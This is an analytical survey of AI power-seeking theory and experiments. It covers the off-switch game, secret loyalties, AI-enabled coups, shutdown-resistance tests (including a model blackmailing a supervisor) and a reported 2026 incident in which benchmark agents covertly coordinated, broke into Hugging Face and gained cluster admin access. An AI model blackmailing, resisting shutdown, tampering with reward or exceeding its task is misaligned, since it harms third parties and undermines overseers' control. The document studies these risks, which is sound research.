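An agent can also have a reason to leave people in charge without valuing their control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models shutdown as a game between a person and a robot that wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Only the person knows U.

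Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If the robot asks first, a rational person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 8. Asking a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision gives the robot information about U that it can't get by acting.

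This incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain, and also if people make mistakes. In the example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability x, asking is worth 8 − 12x, and the robot asks as long as x is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure that U is 10, it asks only if x is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

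The car example makes it sound as though the robot will stop deferring only when it should. But the calculation uses the robot's own beliefs, and a robot that is certain and mistaken has no more reason to ask than one that is certain and right. The game therefore protects people only if the robot stays appropriately uncertain. (Even a robot that knows exactly what people want may have reason to ask, if they know facts about the world that it lacks.)

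Valuing human control for itself gives the robot another reason to ask before acting, one that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose the robot is sure that U is 10 but expects the person to block the action by mistake 10% of the time. Asking is then worth 9 plus the value v that the person places on making the decision. The robot asks if v is more than 1, but acts without asking if v is 0. Learning more about U doesn't change this, but a bigger gap between the robot's judgement and the person's raises the v needed for the robot to ask.

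An agent that wants only information might get it by predicting the person's answer, and it could take away the switch once its predictions were good enough. But an agent that values people's control can't replace their decision with a prediction, however accurate, because the person would no longer be deciding.

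## Influence wanted by a principal or by the agent itself

Many people can run their own affairs at the same time, but a person, firm or state may want influence for itself alone. For example, a candidate wants to win an election, a company wants more of its market, and a government wants more sway over its neighbours. If an agent's principal (the party it serves) wants influence, a faithful agent will seek power, as the principal intended. The principal needs to ensure that the agent seeks power for the principal rather than for itself or anyone else.

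### Whose influence?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses a robot that learns what people want by watching them. If it sees that someone makes coffee every morning and infers that they want coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than want coffee itself. The paper's solution is the same kind of robot as in the off-switch game, one that serves the person's wishes while it learns what they are.

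The mistake does little harm with coffee, because the robot could pour itself a cup and leave plenty for the person, but with influence it can do as much harm as any error could. Suppose an agent and its principal hold all the influence in a firm between them, and the principal's share is x. The intended utility function is x. If "my principal's influence" is changed to "my influence", the agent maximises 1 − x instead, which reverses the ranking of outcomes and gives the worst one the highest score. A mistake about what influence consists of usually does much less harm. If the agent thinks votes matter slightly more than money, and the principal values them equally, the principal still gets most of what they wanted.

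Training may not reveal the mistake. Suppose an agent manages the money for a candidate's campaign. As long as the candidate can take the money back at any time, the candidate controls all the money the agent does, so an agent that wants influence for itself would act the same way as one that wants it for the candidate. Their actions would differ only once the agent could keep the money against the candidate's wishes.

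In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, there is only one human, and the robot's payoff is defined as that human's reward. A trained agent, however, has to learn whom it serves. A finance minister's agent might serve the woman who now holds the post, whoever is finance minister, or whoever sends instructions from the minister's account. These are all the same person until she loses an election or someone steals her password. If she loses, an agent that serves her personally might help her stay in office anyway, while one that serves whoever is minister would work for her successor.

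### Agents loyal to one person

Citizens have most to fear from an agent whose principal wants influence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that military and government leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders, and then stage a coup without winning human supporters. Forethought's summary of the report adds that strikes might fail because AI workers could do the strikers' jobs, and that the new rulers could eventually replace even their loyal followers.

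The leader would see nothing wrong with these systems' values. Better methods for making agents faithful would make such a coup easier, unless developers also limited what agents will do for any principal.

The loyalty might also be secret. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. They report that people can already train such loyalties into models with publicly available parameters, in a form that tests of the models' outputs fail to detect. They also mention a widely used model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but this is weaker evidence of a secret loyalty because it doesn't show that anybody intended the model to serve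 that person. *Secretly Loyal AIs* excludes models that become misaligned by accident.

Secret loyalties vary in how much they require the model to understand. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model might carry out one fixed action when it meets a narrow trigger, or it might constantly judge when and how to help its principal. The second kind of model must understand well who the principal is and what they want. *ML research directions* gives the example of a hidden goal to advance "person X's interests" and to pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems. This would be risky for X too, because if one system passed on a loyalty to the wrong target, its successors might serve themselves, and X couldn't ask the company's auditors to look for the error.

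### Relative power

Influence often matters only relative to what others have. One party's share of the votes on a board can rise only if someone else's falls, so two agents can conflict even if they agree about everything else.

Suppose agents A and B each control half of a city, and the city's welfare is 0.9. If A attacks, it has an 80% chance of gaining full control and a 20% chance of losing all control, and the fighting lowers welfare to 0.7 either way. The table gives A's expected utility for three goals. In each row, B has the same kind of goal as A.

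| What each agent values | A keeps the peace | A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The city's welfare | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The city's welfare plus its own share of control | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Its own share of control | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Agents that care only about welfare have no reason to fight, whatever their odds of winning. In the middle row, A and B care about the same city equally, but A still does better by attacking. Both agents' goals refer to "its own share", but that is a different share for each agent, so they rank outcomes differently.

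A conflict over shares needn't end in a fight, though. In the middle row, B could offer A 80% of the control to avoid one. A would then get 1.7 and B 1.1, while an attack gives them 1.5 and 0.9 on average. The offer fails if A could use its 80% to take the rest. In the bottom row, avoiding a fight gives the two agents nothing extra to share, because their shares always add up to 1 and neither minds the damage.

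An agent that cares only about its share of resources may give up some of its own to make a rival lose more. If A has 60 units and B has 40, an action that destroys 10 of A's units and 20 of B's raises A's share from 60% to 71%. An agent that wanted as many units as possible would not take this action.

The same distinction affects arms races between principals whose agents are perfectly faithful. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith hopes that coordination can prevent many arms races, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. But a state that cared only about its relative strength would gain nothing from an agreement that halved both arsenals.

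### The strategy-stealing assumption

People might be able to live alongside power-seeking agents if they could keep their own share of influence. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a condition under which they could. For any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people must have an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can use for whatever they later decide they want. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some symmetric games can't have a guaranteed winning strategy because the first player could use it instead.

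If the assumption holds, people who start with 30% of all resources and have aligned AI systems can expect to keep about 30% of the influence, because they can copy their rivals' methods without sharing their goals. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competes with a paperclip maximiser by gathering resources in exactly the same way, and behaves differently only at the end, when using them.

If the assumption fails, how much people lose depends on whether the loss happens once or continues. Suppose people and their rivals start with equal resources. If people lose a tenth of theirs once and then match their rivals' growth, they keep 47% of the total forever. But if their resources grow by 9% per step while their rivals' grow by 10%, their share falls to 29% after 100 steps and to 1% after 500.

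Christiano puts one problem in the first category. Some people care less about the long run than an unaligned AI does, and he thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the future's potential value, if careful reflection would have led them to care more about the long run.

Several of the problems Carlsmith lists could be lasting handicaps. People have to protect their fragile bodies. They may refuse to lie, or reject a strategy because it causes suffering. If they want their successors to share their values, they have to use resources to ensure it, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors value can use those resources for something else. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Carlsmith separates these handicaps from the extra resources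 needed to get an AI system to pursue good values, so they could remain after people had solved the alignment problem.

Wei Dai also sees a tension between deferring to people and competing successfully on their behalf. An AI system that respects its user's mistakes will fall behind one that doesn't have to, and people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answers that he has in mind something closer to making the user money and ensuring that the user stays in control of the company and its profits, not instructions like "start a car company". The AI system can then supply strategies its user would never have thought of. This is a good answer to the worry about copying, but it requires the system to understand correctly what staying in control means.

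Christiano stated the assumption for use in arguments, for instance to show that a given AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai suggested treating it as a research goal instead. The assumption looks weak as a prediction, because any one of these handicaps could make it false, and a small, lasting handicap is enough to take away nearly all of people's influence.

### Does competition select for a love of power?

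If agents with different long-run goals can all use the same strategies, competition won't favour one goal over another. A paperclip maximiser will put off making paperclips and gather as many resources as an agent that wants resources for their own sake. This reply works best if the competition eventually ends. If it never ends, the paperclip maximiser must either use some of its resources to make paperclips and grow more slowly, or never make any.

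Carlsmith's main worry is about agents he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent could burn a galaxy to reach the next region slightly sooner, and would capture an extra third of a galaxy as a result. A paperclip maximiser would refuse, because it would end up with less to turn into paperclips, but a locust would accept. If the head start captured two extra galaxies, both would burn the first. Locusts therefore have an advantage only where burning resources wins territory that holds less than was burned. How common such opportunities are depends on the physics of expansion and on whether defence is easier than attack. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on this, though some people he knows are confident that defenders would have the advantage. Where the opportunities exist, other agents could agree among themselves not to waste galaxies,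 but a locust has no reason to join such an agreement.

### Changing one's own values to survive

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that competition could also change the values agents already have. They build on Omohundro's exception to goal preservation, in which an agent adopts a desire for retribution. An agent should change its utility function if it expects the change to produce a better result by its *present* function. This condition will usually hold only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its utility function.

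To put numbers on one of their examples, suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates and loses 3 if it gives her the reward it has promised. Once she has cooperated, it would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so the agent gets 0. If Alice can see the agent rewrite its utility function so that it would lose more than 3 by breaking the promise, she cooperates, and the agent gets 7 by its original utility function.

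Sometimes the best change makes an agent less honest. In another example, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers destroy the castle if they know it is weak, leave it alone if they know it is strong, and raid the fields if they can't tell. An agent that can't lie will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If destruction means a loss of 10 and a raid means a loss of 2, this agent loses 5 on average, while an agent that everyone knows to be a liar loses 2.

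An agent far stronger than everyone else has no reason to change its own utility function to influence others. An agent with a few strong rivals will probably make some changes. The pressure is greatest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, where many agents compete for resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, everyone has the same technology, and the agents don't coordinate to limit the competition. They imagine agents that meet in random pairs every day and can cooperate only by showing each other suitable values. Let p be the share of an agent's utility function devoted to influencing others in this way. If a higher p brings in more resources, agents with p = 0.5 lose out to agents with p = 0.51, which lose out to agents with a still higher p. Eventually p approaches 1, and almost nothing remains of the agents' original goals.

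An agent can also lose its original goal through a series of voluntary changes. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a half-and-half mixture of their goals. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standards, the extra thumbtacks from peace may outweigh the loss of every paperclip, in which case the former paperclip maximiser would agree to start hating paperclips. The paperclip maximiser could have prevented this by forbidding itself any later change that was bad by its original standards, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

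The reply that agents with different goals act alike only partly answers this argument. If rivals can see only behaviour, a paperclip maximiser can keep its promises and fight for survival without changing its values. But in Miller and colleagues' model, partners can see the values themselves, and they prefer an ally that puts 51% of its weight on not betraying friends to one that puts 50% on it. An agent would rather pretend to change its values than change them, so the strength of the argument depends heavily on how well other agents can detect the pretence.

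Even where the argument succeeds, it favours the values of an agent that is a dependable ally and hard to blackmail. These differ from a desire for power for its own sake, which might well drive away partners who could see it. The original goal can also matter more than its weight suggests. If an agent puts 99% of its weight on keeping promises and 1% on paperclips, and it can keep every promise, it will spend all its remaining resources on paperclips. It will make no paperclips only if competition leaves it no resources to spare.

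Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on one utility function is only a possibility. If shared values helped agents cooperate, for example, the agents might limit the competition that had made them alike. But if each valued its *own* survival, sharing that kind of goal would make cooperation harder, as in the divided city. The best values may also depend on other agents' values. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 3 and the passive one gets 1, while two passive agents get 2 each and two aggressive agents get nothing. The population then settles at half aggressive and half passive.

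Competition needn't remove everything people care about. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), argues that human values evolved through Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any sufficiently intelligent, self-reflective agent would be conscious. But he doubts that useful cooperation would extend to the weak, who would include people if AI systems no longer needed them.

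Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require people to restrict this kind of competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents. He is also frightened by how much control this would take, since it could lead to stagnation or totalitarian rule. Anyone planning the kind of coup that Forethought describes would have a strong reason to seize an authority powerful enough to stop every such agent.

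## What experiments on trained systems show

Experimenters have to infer a trained system's goals from its behavior, whereas theorists can stipulate an agent's goals. A system might gather resources or resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. The prompt may have effectively asked it to. If the system is a language model, it may be imitating stories about rebellious machines, many of which appear in the human writing it learned from. It may also have misunderstood the task.

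If a system seeks power as a means, its behaviour should depend on whether power helps. Suppose a model is processing invoices and could give itself an administrator's password. If it takes the password only when that would speed up the work, and the prompt is otherwise the same, it is probably seeking the password as a means. If it takes the password either way, imitation or habit is more likely. Supporting Omohundro's and Bostrom's broader claims would require finding the same pattern across many different goals. Tracing the behaviour to its origin requires further investigation. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, search their training data and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see what changes.

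Early studies fell well short of this. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 put agents into text-based adventure games and counted acts of harm and power-seeking. The results showed some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, but the games' writers had decided which ruthless acts would earn points. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. It might have done so as a way to make money, but it might also have been imitating the many stories in which AI systems copy themselves. Models trained by different methods often also differ in size, data and ability, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method.

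*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a loophole, such as a chance for the model to tamper with its reward or grade its own work. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is good evidence that reward can teach a model to cheat, but weaker evidence about power-seeking, because a model that inflates its score in one game hasn't gained the ability to do anything else.

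### Tests of shutdown resistance

In the best-known test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts this as evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But the emails, like the plot of a thriller, included both a threat to the model and a secret it could use as leverage, so imitation of such stories explains the result about as well as means-end reasoning does.

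Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test, which Thorstad examines in detail. They asked thirteen models to solve mathematics problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told the models that using the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

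Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt instructed the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, and fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions.

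A Google DeepMind team then looked for the cause of the resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that it also vanished in three leading models when the team explained how to shut down (by continuing to request problems), and when the team explained why (a more capable system would replace the models, which would be wiped).

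That last result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards self-preservation, since a system that valued its own survival would have more reason to resist after learning that it was about to be wiped. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that the models had a task, this particular shutdown would interrupt it, and nothing clearly told them which instruction mattered more. On this reading, their reason for resisting was instrumental, but limited to completing the task they had been given. A defender of the wider thesis can reply that a model may recognise that staying on is useful for many goals and still give explicit instructions more weight. The tests with clear instructions can't rule this out, because they measure only which consideration the model acts on.

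Thorstad gives four reasons not to extrapolate to catastrophe. The test involved no serious harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the stubborn resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions weakened it further. The first two are sound. The third is less reassuring, because all three of the most capable models resisted when the instructions were unclear, and real instructions are often unclear. (All three also date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer systems.)

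University of California researchers have studied whether models will protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports that this "peer preservation" became more common when models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying a human instinct to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither would be an instrumental goal. Protecting another model helps with a task only if that model is useful for it, so an experimenter could test for an instrumental motive by varying the other model's usefulness.

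### Consistent and scattered errors

The theory mostly concerns agents that pursue a wrong goal steadily, whereas many failures of language models look haphazard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference. They had models attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, all of it variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the model that always answers 13 and 1 for the model that alternates.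 (For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar split based on the probabilities of the answers.)

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question or programming task, errors were more incoherent in attempts longer than the median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

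Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less coherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

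Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, however, so it can rise even as the variance falls. If the error falls from 100 (80 from bias and 20 from variance) to 10 (2 from bias and 8 from variance), incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The measure also compares results with the designers' target, so it can miss a different goal that a model pursues in varied ways. For example, an agent that sabotaged a random part of a program each time would produce scattered errors while pursuing a single goal.

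Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, which is the most important limit on their findings. They worry that if developers train a capable model on a badly specified objective, the consistent part of the error will come to dominate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a bounded task, which was to retrieve a hidden string by using one specified flaw in a piece of software, submit the result and stop. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, and nobody told them to attack another company.

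METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed large joint projects. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

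They used an AI model to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
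| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. This was the primary motive of about 60 of the 100, while about 30 were primarily looking for solutions or other agents' records. Many agents already had a way to work out the hidden string by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Early reports had described a search for answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

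OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver. The two accounts are compatible, since most of the agents had both aims. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, made the classifications, and METR didn't have time to check them closely.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the string, so agents could have submitted it days earlier. The attack added nothing to their scores.

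### Instrumental behaviour on a bounded task

The incident largely rules out one rival explanation for apparent power-seeking, that the agents thought the attack was part of their task. The prompt contained no request for the attack and restricted the agents to the specified flaw. The agents misread how OpenAI would score them, but they often wrote that their actions were outside the task's scope. Imitation is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had trained some models to work in groups, and agents on the message board may have treated requests from others as instructions. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

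Even so, the agents' behaviour fits the instrumental account quite well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Carlsmith's comparison between a rogue option and the best alternative suggests why. An agent with an impossible task can expect almost nothing from honest work. If a failed attempt to cheat would leave it no worse off, even a tiny chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, unless the agent dislikes cheating more than it values success. The task was bounded, but that gave these agents no reason to stop, because they hadn't finished it and saw no permitted way to finish.

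The agents also sought resources with many uses. Two thirds of the sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. This resembles Bostrom's resource acquisition more closely than anything in the shutdown tests does. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. METR didn't investigate that period, so its findings about motives may not apply to it.

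Self-preservation fits the agents' behavior much less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs, to give the others information about the scorer. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects a score near zero loses little by helping, but concern for its own score doesn't explain why it would help at all. Agents may have learned to cooperate in training and continued to do so with agents they didn't know.

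OpenAI's review of the training supports part of this explanation. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents tried more often to find hidden files or evaluation code and to probe the limits of their tools, and training reinforced these attempts. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also increased, which OpenAI believes began as a generalisation from training in groups. This fits Ngo and colleagues' point that training can reward power-seeking when power helps a system score well. But METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident, so no outside researcher has tested whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had believed it held nothing useful.

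### Outcomes, stable goals and horizons

Much of the theory assumes that agents care only about outcomes, keep the same utility function and look far ahead, but the evidence that trained systems do each of these things is uneven.

None of these experiments has found a system that cares only about outcomes. During the incident, some agents refused to join the attack. Others rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner because they considered it social engineering, although METR found that such objections rarely limited what agents did. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. A system that cared only about outcomes would change its behaviour that much only if the new setting changed its goal, its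 options or its chances of success. The agents in the incident came close to caring only about outcomes, but they did so in a setting without those safeguards.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), but every model tested drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer.

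Goals changed more on the message board, where OpenAI found that agents adopted aims from one another. One agent noted that its task had been an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to guard their final goals, but these agents, which were capable enough to break into a well-defended company, often took up other agents' goals with little resistance. Some agents sacrificed their own runs, which makes it hard to argue that their final goal was always to pass the test and that only their instrumental goals changed.

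The evidence for long horizons is weakest. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a simpler motivation, in which a system wants high reward on the current episode and cares about nothing later. Most of what the agents did in July fits this, since a few days of preparation could help within a run that lasted several days. Agents that left information for others to use after their own runs ended do not fit, because they acted for results they would never see. But those results were only hours or days away and concerned the same benchmark. *Fitness-Seekers* also considers systems that want to be deployed regardless of reward, a goal that could give them a reason to look beyond the episode.

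A test like the one with the customer-service agent and the password could reveal a goal that outlasts the task, but none of these studies ran one. The July transcripts are much stronger evidence of a goal to pass the current evaluation than of any long-run goal.
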